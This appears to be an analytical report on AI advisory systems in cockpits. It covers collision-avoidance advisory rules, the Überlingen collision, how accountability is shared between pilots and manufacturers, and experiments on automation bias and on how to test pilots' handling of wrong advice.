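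Seeing the other aircraft does not free a pilot from the duty to follow the advisory. EASA warns in its safety bulletin *ACAS II* (2020) that the aircraft in view may not be the one that triggered the advisory, and that judging an encounter by eye can be misleading, particularly at night. The duty applies in all classes of airspace and in all weather.

The US rules are looser. Federal regulations allow a pilot to deviate from a clearance in response to an advisory, and an FAA circular, quoted in the pilots' forum thread *Crew ignored TCAS RA* (2016), gives advice on how to respond. The circular makes an exception for crews who have definitely seen the aircraft that caused the advisory and can therefore ensure separation. It also warns that a crew that doesn't respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation".

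Pilots have less freedom with a collision avoidance advisory than with a diversion list, partly because another crew depends on their response. The CAA's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)* explains that the systems on two equipped aircraft coordinate their advisories, so a crew that ignores its advisory also restricts the options of the other aircraft's system. The other crew is then less protected than if the first aircraft had carried no such equipment.

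Once an aircraft leaves its clearance to follow an advisory, or its pilot reports one, the controller is no longer responsible for keeping that aircraft apart from others affected by the manoeuvre. After the pilot's report, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". During those seconds, the software selects the manoeuvre and the pilot has to fly it. The pilot in command keeps the final say, but in Europe can use it only to refuse a dangerous manoeuvre, not to try a better one.

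Even flying the manoeuvre doesn't always require a pilot. IATA, the airlines' trade association, recommends that crews disengage the autopilot and follow the advisory by hand, but an Airbus autopilot mode can fly the manoeuvre for them.

A machine-learning collision-advisory system could therefore be at Level 1B, where the user has full authority, even though the law requires the user to obey it. The label "advisory" correctly describes what the system does but does not indicate whether the pilot may refuse, so the ConOps should state this separately. For the pilot flying, "follows the advisory at once unless the manoeuvre would endanger the aircraft" is more accurate than "decides whether to follow the advisory".

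It is less clear whether the duty would apply to pyCASX. EU law defines an airborne collision avoidance system as one that uses radar transponder signals. It defines the version that pilots must obey as one that gives vertical advisories. pyCASX relies on ADS-B position broadcasts and can also advise turns. A lawyer could therefore argue that pilots could disregard its advice, even though they would have no more time to judge it than TCAS II allows.

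### The Überlingen collision

The strict duty to follow an advisory came after a collision in which one crew followed TCAS and the other followed a controller. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M hit a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft. The quotations and times below come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), in which Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute from cockpit recorders, radar and TCAS data.

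Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet under Zurich's control. One controller was handling all the traffic at two workstations while his colleague rested, an arrangement managers had tolerated for years. Technicians had put the radar system into a reduced mode that removed its visual collision warning, and the main telephone lines were off. The controller was also busy with a delayed Airbus on another frequency.

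| Seconds before collision | Boeing 757 | Tupolev | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Receives a traffic alert | Receives a traffic alert | |
| 43 | | | Begins telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS: "Descend, descend"; the captain complies | TCAS: "Climb, climb", just as the pilot begins to descend | |
| 33 | | The copilot points out the "climb" advisory; the instructor replies, "He is guiding us down" | |
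| 29 | | Continues to descend | Repeats the instruction, then gives the wrong position for the Boeing |
| 22 | TCAS: "Increase descent" | | |
| 13 | Reports a "TCAS descent" | | Doesn't notice the report |
| 8 | | TCAS: "Increase climb"; the copilot calls out the advisory again | |

The pilot in command of the Tupolev was an instructor in the right-hand seat, who also handled the radio. The copilot who questioned the descent sat behind the pilots and had no official function on that flight. The BFU concluded that he was apparently the only person in the cockpit who judged the later advisory correctly.

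The controller's instruction came too late to keep the required distance, but by itself it would have prevented the collision. The TCAS advisories would also have prevented it if both crews had followed them. The aircraft collided because one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed TCAS, so both descended.

#### Why did the Tupolev crew descend?

The Tupolev's flight manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS advisory. But it also described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions and listed the response to "climb" under the heading "Recommendation to the crew". The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that the controller had priority. The crew had passed a course on TCAS but never practised with it in a simulator.

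ICAO was no clearer in its procedures. It said that nothing should prevent pilots from using their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. The BFU considered this freedom incompatible with the way TCAS works. It accepted in principle that the pilot should have the final decision, but argued that a pilot has no better basis for deciding than TCAS provides.

Albright (2012), in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, describes an earlier near-collision in nearly identical circumstances, between two airliners carrying 677 people over Japan in January 2001. He also writes that US rules already gave TCAS priority over controllers, and considers it unfair to put the blame squarely on the Russian pilots.

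#### What changed in the rules

In October 2002, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow resolution advisories whatever the controller had instructed. Its final report added that pilots should never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to an advisory. ICAO tightened its procedures. *ACAS* (2013), a blog post for controllers, summarises the new version, under which crews must follow the advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The EU rule's wording is very close to the BFU's.

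The BFU criticised a sentence in ICAO's Annex 2 that left pilots responsible for taking whatever action "will best avert collision", because it didn't specify what to do about an advisory. The CAA's *SERA.3201 General* still contains that sentence. It does less harm now because a separate rule specifies what the pilot should do, but after an accident it could still support the argument that the pilot should have known better than the machine.

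Even with clearer rules, some crews still did not follow their advisories correctly. A forum post by Squawk7777 (2013) reproduces a summary of the Swiss investigation into a 2011 near-collision close to Bern. One crew began to follow its advisory but then obeyed the controller instead, and the aircraft passed 50 feet apart vertically and 0.6 nautical miles apart horizontally. *TCAS Trouble* (Shieff, 2020) reports that crews over central Europe flew only 38 per cent of advisories correctly in one year.

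#### Who answered for it?

German law limits the BFU's investigations to preventing future accidents and excludes blame and liability, so the BFU did not try to answer this question. It named two immediate causes, the late instruction and the Tupolev's descent against its advisory, and traced them to contradictory rules and poor management in Zurich.

Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, accepted the criticism of its training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four of its employees of negligent homicide. Spanish courts later held two companies behind the TCAS equipment liable to relatives of the passengers, although the Tupolev's crew had done the opposite of what TCAS advised. A man who had lost his wife and children in the collision killed the controller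 in 2004, before any of these rulings.

### What do pilots' organisations want?

Pilots' organisations argue that people who are accountable for a decision must have matching control over it. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) published a joint position in 2025. In ECA and IFALPA's *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, they set conditions for any AI system used in flight:

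- It presents options, never a fixed outcome.
- The pilot can see how it selected the options and how confident it is in each.
- The pilot chooses an option, or none of them, and starts every action.
- The pilot can override any automation that the AI feeds.

ECA and IFALPA also worry that if pilot and machine shared a decision, it might be unclear who was liable, and people might act to protect themselves instead of choosing the best outcome. For example, the captain might follow the list because that is easier to defend. They also want a reliable record of what the system displayed at any time, which investigators would need to work out whether the captain at Lyon could have known about the closed runway.

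#### Which systems would fail?

A diversion adviser that ranks several airports, gives its reasons and displays a range for the fuel estimate would meet all four conditions. FOR-DEC AI might too, if it only helps crews compare options. Several other systems in EASA's guidance and in research would not:

| System | Offers options? | Does the pilot start every action? |
|---|---|---|
| Radio-frequency suggestion | No, only one frequency | Yes, by accepting it |
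| pyCASX | No, only one manoeuvre | Yes |
| Boeing's taxi system | Partly; the crew can change the route | No; it steers around obstacles by itself |
| Proxima | Not always | No |

The radio-frequency system fails only on a strict reading. A controller assigns one frequency, so offering three would be less safe than offering one that the pilot can correct.

pyCASX is a more serious problem for the pilots' position. A display that offered "climb", "descend" and "turn left", each with a confidence figure, would use up the time the pilot needs to respond. It would also give back the freedom of choice that the BFU blamed ICAO for allowing. TCAS II escapes the position only because it contains no AI. The organisations apply the rule to every AI system, "whatever the intended capability", so they would need an exception for collision avoidance or would have to oppose AI-based successors to equipment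 that pilots must already obey.

Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system certified in 2020, can select an airport and land a small aircraft when the pilot is incapacitated. The rule would also exclude an AI-based version of this system, because an unconscious pilot can't start an action.

#### How do regulators and manufacturers differ?

EASA's guidance accepts single suggestions at Level 1B and automatic action at Level 2A, which is more than the pilots' organisations would allow. In effect, EASA treats the power to stop an action as sufficient control, while the pilots also want the power to start it. Requiring the pilot to press a button adds little burden to a route change with minutes to spare, and it gives a clear record of who decided. But if a manoeuvre must begin within seconds, the same requirement could delay it long enough to lose the separation that the system is meant to provide.

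The FAA is closer to the pilots in insisting that AI is a tool. It also holds that responsibility shifts to the designer along with the work, which would address part of the pilots' concern about liability without banning automatic action.

Manufacturers tend to emphasise that the pilot makes the final decision, as Kairós Aeroespacial does for FOR-DEC AI. This reassures pilots about their authority but does little to address accountability, because a manufacturer could use the same statement in its defence after an accident.

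### What do other aviation professionals think?

EASA surveyed aviation professionals about the ethics of AI in 2024 and 2025. Respondents judged eight hypothetical cases by how comfortable they would be with the system and whether they would trust and accept it (Berlenga, 2025, *Ethics for AI in Aviation*). The cases included an AI system that supports pilots in go-arounds and one that works in a team with the respondent.

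EASA's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a summary of the results, gives an average of 4.4 on a seven-point scale across comfort, trust and acceptance. Berlenga interprets this score, slightly above the midpoint of 4, as the lack of a clear opinion.

Two thirds of respondents rejected at least one of the eight cases. Each case could still have been fairly widely accepted, because every respondent had eight chances to object. If people rejected each case independently with a probability of 13 per cent, about two thirds would reject at least one. Real answers are not independent, so the calculation shows only that this is possible.

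Respondents agreed far more about regulation. Slides published by ICAO give the share who wanted it in six of the cases:

| Case | Want regulation | Want EASA to oversee it |
|---|---|---|
| Teaming with AI | 98.3% | 68.0% |
| Monitoring pilots' physiological data | 93.1% | 60.1% |
| Risk of losing skills | 89.2% | 76.5% |
| Speech recognition in voice communications | 87.9% | 58.8% |
| Assigning crew to flights | 82.7% | 51.8% |
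| Assigning airlines to terminals | 80.5% | 58.6% |

The teaming case had the highest figure. Berlenga links regulation in this case specifically to responsibility and accountability. She also lists accountability, data protection and threats to their profession among the reasons people gave for rejecting systems. The survey is therefore good evidence that professionals want someone to settle who answers for AI-assisted work. It is weaker evidence for any particular answer, such as the one ECA and IFALPA propose, because opinions about imagined systems may change once people have used real ones.

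### Can a pilot become a "moral crumple zone"?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had only limited control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the human operator of a highly automated system can absorb the moral and legal force of an accident, and so protect the technology and the companies behind it.

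Elish argues that automation divides control among designers, managers, software and operators, but people's ideas about responsibility change more slowly and still focus on the person nearest the controls. After an accident, the operator's last action is easier to identify than a design decision made ten years earlier. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Public discussion focused on their errors, but Elish argues that automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

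An advisory system could produce the same result less visibly, because its ConOps records that the pilot decides. Suppose the captain who chose Lyon had seen only the airport's name and a fuel figure from the model, with nothing to compare it with. The captain would have had full authority on paper, but could only have trusted the system or ignored it, and would have had to defend either choice afterwards.

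#### Replies to the argument

One reply is that liability law often holds companies responsible rather than the person operating the system. Airlines pay most passenger claims, and Spanish courts held the equipment makers liable over the Überlingen collision. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to leave others to pay. But a pilot can also lose a licence, job or reputation, or face prosecution, and a manufacturer's compensation to victims doesn't undo any of these harms.

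Aviation has a second safeguard, known as "just culture". Under EU Regulation 376/2014, this means staff should not face punishment for actions or decisions in keeping with their experience and training, although gross negligence and wilful violations remain punishable. A captain who relied on the adviser in the way the airline had taught would have a good claim to this protection. The protection is weaker against prosecutors, because national criminal law still applies.

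Others might object that Elish's description doesn't fit airline pilots, who are highly trained and can refuse advice. They might also argue that accountability keeps pilots attentive, and that excusing them would encourage the complacency EASA warns about. This is persuasive for an adviser that shows its reasons and leaves an hour for discussion, but much less so for a resolution advisory, where the law requires the pilot to act without deliberating.

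In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for such control, which can help identify who should answer for a decision. The system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people concerned, and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one designer or user who understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for its effects. For a resolution advisory, a designer or certification engineer fits the second condition better than the pilot does.

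This suggests that people should answer for what they could have known and changed in the time they had, which is a more precise rule than "the pilot decides" or "blame the manufacturer". The captain can answer for missing a runway closure that appeared in the crew's notices, and the airline for a training course that never mentioned checking the notices. The manufacturer has to answer for a fuel estimate that nobody in the cockpit could check. To apply this rule, someone still has to establish what a crew can check during an emergency, and the developer's word alone is not enough.

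## Do pilots use advice the way the concept of operations assumes?

A developer who writes "the pilot decides" in a ConOps assumes that pilots will accept the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. If they do, the system can be safe even though the model sometimes makes mistakes, because the crew will stop most of those mistakes. The pilot's decision adds little protection if pilots accept nearly everything.

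Pilots may rely on advice more or less than the concept of operations assumes. A captain who accepts Lyon without reading the notice about its closed runway shows automation bias. Researchers call acting on wrong advice in this way a commission error. Automation bias also causes omission errors, in which a crew misses a problem because the system gave no warning of it. The opposite failure is disuse. A captain who stops opening the list because it once recommended a closed airport loses the benefit of advice that is usually good. Ternus uses "automation bias" for both over-reliance and distrust, but it is useful to distinguish them because a measure that reduces one can increase the other.

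A trial has to include some wrong advice to detect automation bias. Recent trials of cockpit assistants have focused instead on whether pilots like the system and how it affects their workload.

### Recent cockpit assistants

#### The Intelligent Pilot Advisory System

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) first designed its diversion adviser, the Intelligent Pilot Advisory System (IPAS), for emergencies. Djartov and Würfel (2025) report that pilots who tried that version found it helpful. Ternus's version for normal flights monitors the route and the destination, sends messages about weather and closures, and recommends a response. It is intended for airline pilots, and most of the 18 who tested it were first officers.

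Each pilot flew two simulated flights to Munich. On the flight from Dublin, the system reported a strong crosswind 240 nautical miles from the airport and, 15 miles later, warned that the wind exceeded the company's limit. On the flight from Madrid, snow closed one runway and then threatened to close both. Half the pilots could open extra pages with the source of each message, a confidence scale and detailed airport data. The other half had only the messages and the list of airports.

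Sixteen of the 18 pilots said they would like to use the system regularly, and they rated its usability at about 75 out of 100, where 68 is average. The extra pages made no significant difference to any measure of trust except one question, which asked whether the pilots had enough information to trust the system appropriately. After the second flight, pilots with the extra pages rated this 3.78 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.67 for the others. Ternus compared the groups on many questions, so one significant difference could be due to chance. Several pilots had also forgotten that they could click on a message to see the explanation.

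The trial could not show whether pilots would catch an error, as none of the messages Ternus describes was wrong. There was no working AI behind the display, and Ternus wrote the messages with help from two pilots and an aerospace engineer. All the measures were pilots' self-reports, and the volunteers already had a fairly positive attitude to AI.

After the crosswind warning, most pilots said they would prepare for a diversion and wait to see how the wind developed, but three said they would divert at once. When the system recommended a new altitude or speed to avoid turbulence, most said they would follow the advice, but two preferred to wait until they felt the turbulence. Both responses to each message are defensible, so a developer can't assume that all crews will act on the same advice in the same way.

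#### The Airborne Digital Assistant

Collins Aerospace and Boeing developed the Airborne Digital Assistant (AIR-DA) in the EU project JARVIS. During taxi and take-off, it follows the radio exchange with air traffic control and helps pilots comply with instructions and clearances. In cruise it supports their situation awareness and decisions, and later it helps them prepare for arrival and landing. According to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, the project has also developed assistants for controllers and airport operators.

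DLR (2025) tested AIR-DA with 21 commercial pilots between 29 September and 30 October 2025. Each pilot faced three flight situations, once with the assistant and once without. The researchers recorded the pilots' strategic decisions, eye movements, workload, situation awareness and trust. DLR was still evaluating the data in November.

The design has two advantages over the IPAS trial. Comparing the same pilot with and without the assistant shows whether the advice changes decisions, and eye tracking can show whether a pilot looked at other evidence before accepting it. But DLR doesn't mention any deliberately wrong advice in its account. If there was none, the results may show that AIR-DA helps when it works, but not what happens when its advice is wrong.

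#### An assistant that gave wrong advice by accident

SafeTeam, another EU project, tested an assistant that predicts whether an approach will become unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast. It displays "Stabilize" about four nautical miles before the runway so that the crew can correct the problem or go around. *Human-machine collaboration in destabilized approaches* (Beller, Bjurling and colleagues, 2025) reports on simulator sessions with five pilots from three airlines.

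The pilots flew 24 approaches, eight of which were unstable. The prediction model flagged only one of the eight, along with one stable approach, so its precision was 50 per cent and its recall was 12.5 per cent.

The pilots went around once, on the approach the model had correctly flagged. The pilot said that the decision was already forming and the alert helped confirm it. Beller and colleagues claim a safety benefit for go-arounds in the report's abstract, but concede in their discussion that they had too few cases to measure one.

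Pilots rated their situation awareness higher with the assistant on (9.56 on an 11-point scale) than without it (8.19). Yet the model produced only two alerts in 24 approaches, so pilots saw no message on most flights. They may have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the approach was stable. If so, the assistant made them more confident while its model missed seven of eight unstable approaches. This should worry developers because it could lead to omission errors, although five pilots are too few to establish the effect.

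#### HAIKU and other trials

According to CORDIS, the EU project HAIKU set out to build prototype assistants for airline pilots, air taxis, drones, remote control towers and air traffic controllers. One of its cockpit prototypes, *FOCUS*, helps pilots who have just had a sudden shock regulate their stress and then rebuild their picture of the situation. In a qualitative evaluation, five professional pilots used it during two surprising events in an A320 simulator. A startled pilot is probably less able than usual to judge advice, so a later trial should include a case where the assistant is wrong about the event.

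DLR's *Study on the Next Generation Intelligent Cockpit* (2025) describes tests of a Virtual Co-Pilot (an onboard app) and a Remote Co-Pilot with 14 airline pilots. The project's leader saw great potential for reducing workload. Lower workload is a benefit, but it doesn't by itself show that pilots use advice as intended, because pilots who stop checking the advice also have less to do.

### What happens when the advice is wrong?

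#### Replanning a route around storms

Older experiments tested the assumption more directly. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to replan flights around bad weather. Each pilot used one of three versions of a planning tool:

- In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route on a map, and the computer calculated its fuel, time and best altitudes.
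- In the constraints version, the pilot could also set limits, such as the most turbulence to accept, and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- In the automatic version, the computer proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem, and the pilot could still use the other tools.

In the first case, a line of thunderstorms blocked the way and all 30 pilots went north of it. In the second, the pilots could go north or south, but winds made the northern side faster and cheaper.

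| Version | Case 1: flew the route the computer would propose | Case 2: went north, the efficient side |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Constraints | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Automatic | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The second case shows the benefit of good advice. Four sketching pilots chose southern routes, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 per cent more fuel. Three of the sketching pilots hadn't looked at the wind map. Seven of the ten pilots with the constraints version hadn't looked at it either, but nearly all of them still chose the right route because the computer had taken the wind into account. Someone who saw only their final choices might conclude that they had weighed the advice well.

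In the first case, most of the sketching pilots left more room between the aircraft and the storm, and some said aloud that the forecast might be wrong. The pilots with the other versions mostly checked the computer's route on a map of the whole country and accepted it. Four of the ten sketching pilots worked out routes on both sides of the storm, but none of the other 20 did.

Layton and colleagues considered "over-reliance" too shallow an explanation. The sketching pilots had to zoom in to draw a route one leg at a time, and on the enlarged map they could see how close the next leg came to the storm. The other pilots had no reason to zoom in. On this account, a pilot can accept bad advice without being unusually trusting, because the design removes the step where the pilot would have seen the problem.

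For the third case, the team chose a flight on which the automatic proposal was poor. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain, so it routed the aircraft from Cheyenne towards San Antonio through a gap between two severe storms. The pilots knew that storms in Texas can grow and merge quickly. Pilots who received this route automatically were more likely to choose it, so later researchers often cite the experiment as evidence of automation bias.

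The computer in that case made its mistake without malfunctioning. Smith, McCoy and colleagues argued in an earlier report on the work, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, that the model behind such a tool is likely to be incomplete for any complex real-world task. A ConOps that leaves out engine failures leads to the same kind of mistake, in which every calculation is correct but the recommendation is wrong.

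*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes how the team repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. If dispatchers can see the adviser's list, the developer should test them too, because a dispatcher who has accepted the same wrong recommendation is not an independent check on the captain.

#### Information or commands?

In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (2001), Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder compared two ways of presenting advice to pilots about ice on the aircraft. Ice on the wing and ice on the tail can both cause a stall, but they require nearly opposite responses, so a wrong diagnosis is dangerous.

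In a study by Sarter and Schroeder, 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed them what to do. When the information was accurate, pilots with either display handled the ice better than those without one. When it was inaccurate, they did worse than the pilots with no aid, especially if they had the command display. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

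Under EASA's scheme, the status display would be at Level 1A and the command display at Level 1B. EASA states that the user keeps full authority at both levels, but the experiment suggests that pilots with the command display were less able to use that authority when the system was wrong.

A more recent helicopter experiment with eight pilots found a similar effect. It compared an advisory display that suggested a single path, a display that showed all possible paths, and a basic navigation display. In unusual situations, pilots chose the best solution in 6 of 16 cases with the advisory display and in 14 of 16 with each of the other two. They nevertheless preferred the advisory display, especially in the unusual situations. The sample is small, but the result suggests that high satisfaction scores are poor evidence that pilots use advice well.

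#### A false fire warning

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave airline pilots a false engine-fire message in a simulator. The engine's instruments stayed normal, which was evidence against a fire, but every pilot who received the message shut the engine down. About two thirds later remembered seeing at least one other sign of a fire, although there had been none.

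Because of these false memories, some pilots asked after a trial whether they checked the advice may say yes when they didn't. Recordings of what they looked at and which pages they opened are more reliable than their answers.

### How well do pilots follow resolution advisories?

In *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007), James Kuchar and Ann Drumm analysed radar recordings of aircraft around Boston that had received a "climb" advisory from the collision avoidance system, TCAS. Only about one pilot in eight responded as quickly and strongly as the system's designers had assumed. Nearly two thirds moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and about a quarter moved the opposite way.

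Some of the pilots who did the opposite may have seen the other aircraft and judged that they were clear of it, which US guidance allows. Shieff's figure for central Europe, where the rules don't allow this, is also low, with 38 per cent flown correctly. The two figures differ in year, rules and definitions, so they can't show which region's pilots respond better.

Neither figure measures how often pilots deliberately rejected the advice. A pilot who climbs at 900 feet per minute when the display calls for 1,500 has accepted the advisory but flown it badly. Others may be startled, distracted by a controller's instruction or reluctant to disturb the passengers. A developer who counted all of these as disuse might try to persuade pilots to trust the system, but a pilot who already trusts it and responds too gently would benefit more from simulator practice or the autopilot mode that flies the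 advisory.

The diversion and collision cases also need different tests of success. A crew that accepts every diversion recommendation has failed to do its job, but European rules require crews to follow every resolution advisory they safely can.

### Do the remedies work?

#### Giving reasons

Pilots ask for the reasons behind advice. In the IPAS trial, they particularly valued knowing the source of each message, and several wanted a link to the original data. The SafeTeam pilots wanted the "Stabilize" message to name the problem, such as excess speed. One pilot estimated that working out which value the message referred to took an extra three seconds, and feared that a false alert could send a busy pilot searching for a fault that didn't exist.

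A reason that points to evidence outside the model, such as "Runway open, according to a notice issued at 14:10", gives the crew something to check and can help them catch an error. A plausible sentence that only repeats the model's conclusion may just make the recommendation more persuasive. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied people doing tasks such as judging the tone of a review, and found that explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. Pilots are more highly trained than those participants but have less time.

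#### Showing confidence

The best evidence for showing pilots an aid's confidence comes from another icing experiment. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (2006), John McGuirl and Sarter compared two groups of instructor pilots, 30 in all. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other saw its continuously updated confidence in each diagnosis. The second group had fewer stalls and was more likely to try a different response when the first didn't work.

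This qualifies the earlier icing result by suggesting that pilots can use an imperfect aid better if they know when to doubt it. The confidence figure helps only if it is accurate. A model trained without examples of engine failure may still assign high confidence to its ranking after one.

Pilots also differ on whether they want the confidence figure. In the IPAS trial, many were unsure what they would gain from the confidence scale, and several said they would need experience with the system before they could interpret it. Airline pilots who commented on two early prototypes of a diversion aid wanted a guarantee that such a system was trustworthy, and refused to work out during an emergency how far to trust it. Their objection is reasonable, because a crew with smoke in the cockpit has more urgent work. When confidence is low, the system could instead withhold its recommendation and display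 only the airport data.

#### Asking the pilot to decide first

A captain who names an airport before seeing the list has to think about the choice, and any disagreement with the system becomes obvious. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar methods in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 people making decisions about meals. The methods reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

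The pilots who had to sketch their own routes in 1994 considered the uncertainty in the forecast more carefully, but four of them missed the better side of the storm in the second case. Asking pilots to decide first and then showing them the computer's route might have combined the benefits of both methods. But it would have taken longer, and pilots could not use it for a manoeuvre that has to begin in five seconds.

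A lighter version would ask the crew only for their requirements, such as a minimum runway length. This may not be enough, because in the first storm case, pilots who could set limits and then request a route explored no more alternatives than those who received a route automatically.

#### Supporting the pilot before a decision is needed

*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) examines "continuous support", which helps pilots work forwards from the information to their own decision, rather than start with a recommendation and work backwards to check it. In a mixed-methods study with 32 professional pilots, this support helped them think beyond the system's limits. When the researchers combined it with recommendations, the pilots also decided faster.

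This is promising for a diversion adviser because it could let pilots think carefully and still decide quickly. During a quiet cruise, the system could point out which airports have a closed runway or worsening weather, so a captain who later needed to divert would already know about those problems. The study also found that events can disrupt this forward reasoning. Continuous messages also take up attention. In the IPAS trial, some pilots found the pop-up messages distracting, while others failed to notice new ones.

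#### Relying on training or a second pilot

In *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested whether a second pilot, training about automation bias, or on-screen prompts to verify automated information would reduce the bias in professional crews. Two pilots together were still subject to it, and neither the training nor the prompts had a measurable effect.

One experiment can't rule out that better training would work. Practice in which the adviser is wrong may work better than a lecture saying it can be, because pilots learn what an error looks like. A developer who relies on such training should show that the effect lasts until the next session, not just until the end of the day.

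### What should the ConOps state and measure?

The entry "The captain reviews the recommendation" leaves out almost everything that mattered in the experiments. For the diversion adviser, a more useful entry would read: "Before accepting, the captain compares the fuel estimate with the conventional fuel display and reads the notices for the chosen airport. This takes about 40 seconds. The crew cannot check the model's weighting of wind against distance." The 40 seconds is an invented figure, but a test team could measure the actual time. The entry's last sentence is just as important, because it identifies an error that the manufacturer has to control without the pilot's help.

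The developer should also specify what the crew does when the system gives no advice, when its advice conflicts with their judgment, and when it withdraws its advice. For a resolution advisory, the entry should describe the expected response as a distribution of delays and climb rates, taken from flight data where possible.

#### Why agreement is a poor measure

The percentage of recommendations that pilots accept is a poor measure of how well they judge the advice. Suppose an adviser makes 100 recommendations, four of them for unsuitable airports. A crew that accepts them all has 100 per cent agreement and lands at a suitable airport 96 times. A second crew rejects three of the bad recommendations and ten of the good ones, choosing a suitable airport each time. Its agreement is only 87 per cent, but it lands at a suitable airport 99 times.

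A trial should therefore report separately how often pilots accept correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice. It also needs a group without the adviser, because Sarter and Schroeder's pilots did worse when the aid was wrong than when they had no aid. The wrong advice should come after a run of good advice, as it would in service, and without a warning that errors are coming. It should include plausible mistakes, such as a fuel figure that is 20 minutes too high, as well as obvious ones.

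Besides the final choice, the researchers should record:

- what the pilots looked at before accepting, and for how long
- how long they took to decide, with and without the adviser
- whether they noticed an error later and could still recover from it
- how their workload changed, including the workload of the pilot monitoring

#### How many pilots?

Even if no pilot in a small trial accepts wrong advice, pilots in general may still accept it often. Suppose each of *n* pilots receives one wrong recommendation and all of them reject it. The highest acceptance rate consistent with this result, at 95 per cent confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This is about 45 per cent for five pilots and about 15 per cent for 18. To bring it below 5 per cent, the developer would need 59 pilots, all rejecting the wrong recommendation. The calculation assumes that the pilots are typical of the airline's crews,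 which volunteers with an interest in AI may not be.

Few developers will test 59 pilots on every possible error, but they can start with the most harmful errors that the ConOps relies on the crew to catch. If a trial shows that pilots miss one of these, the developer has to change the display, add an automatic check or stop claiming the pilot as a safeguard against that error.

Airlines can continue the measurement in service. They already record enough flight data to compare each response to a resolution advisory with the required climb or descent. Diversions are much rarer, so one airline would need years to collect a useful number. Pooling records from several airlines would be quicker. Each record would need the list as the crew saw it, the pages they opened, the airport they chose, and an independent judgement of whether the first recommendation was good.
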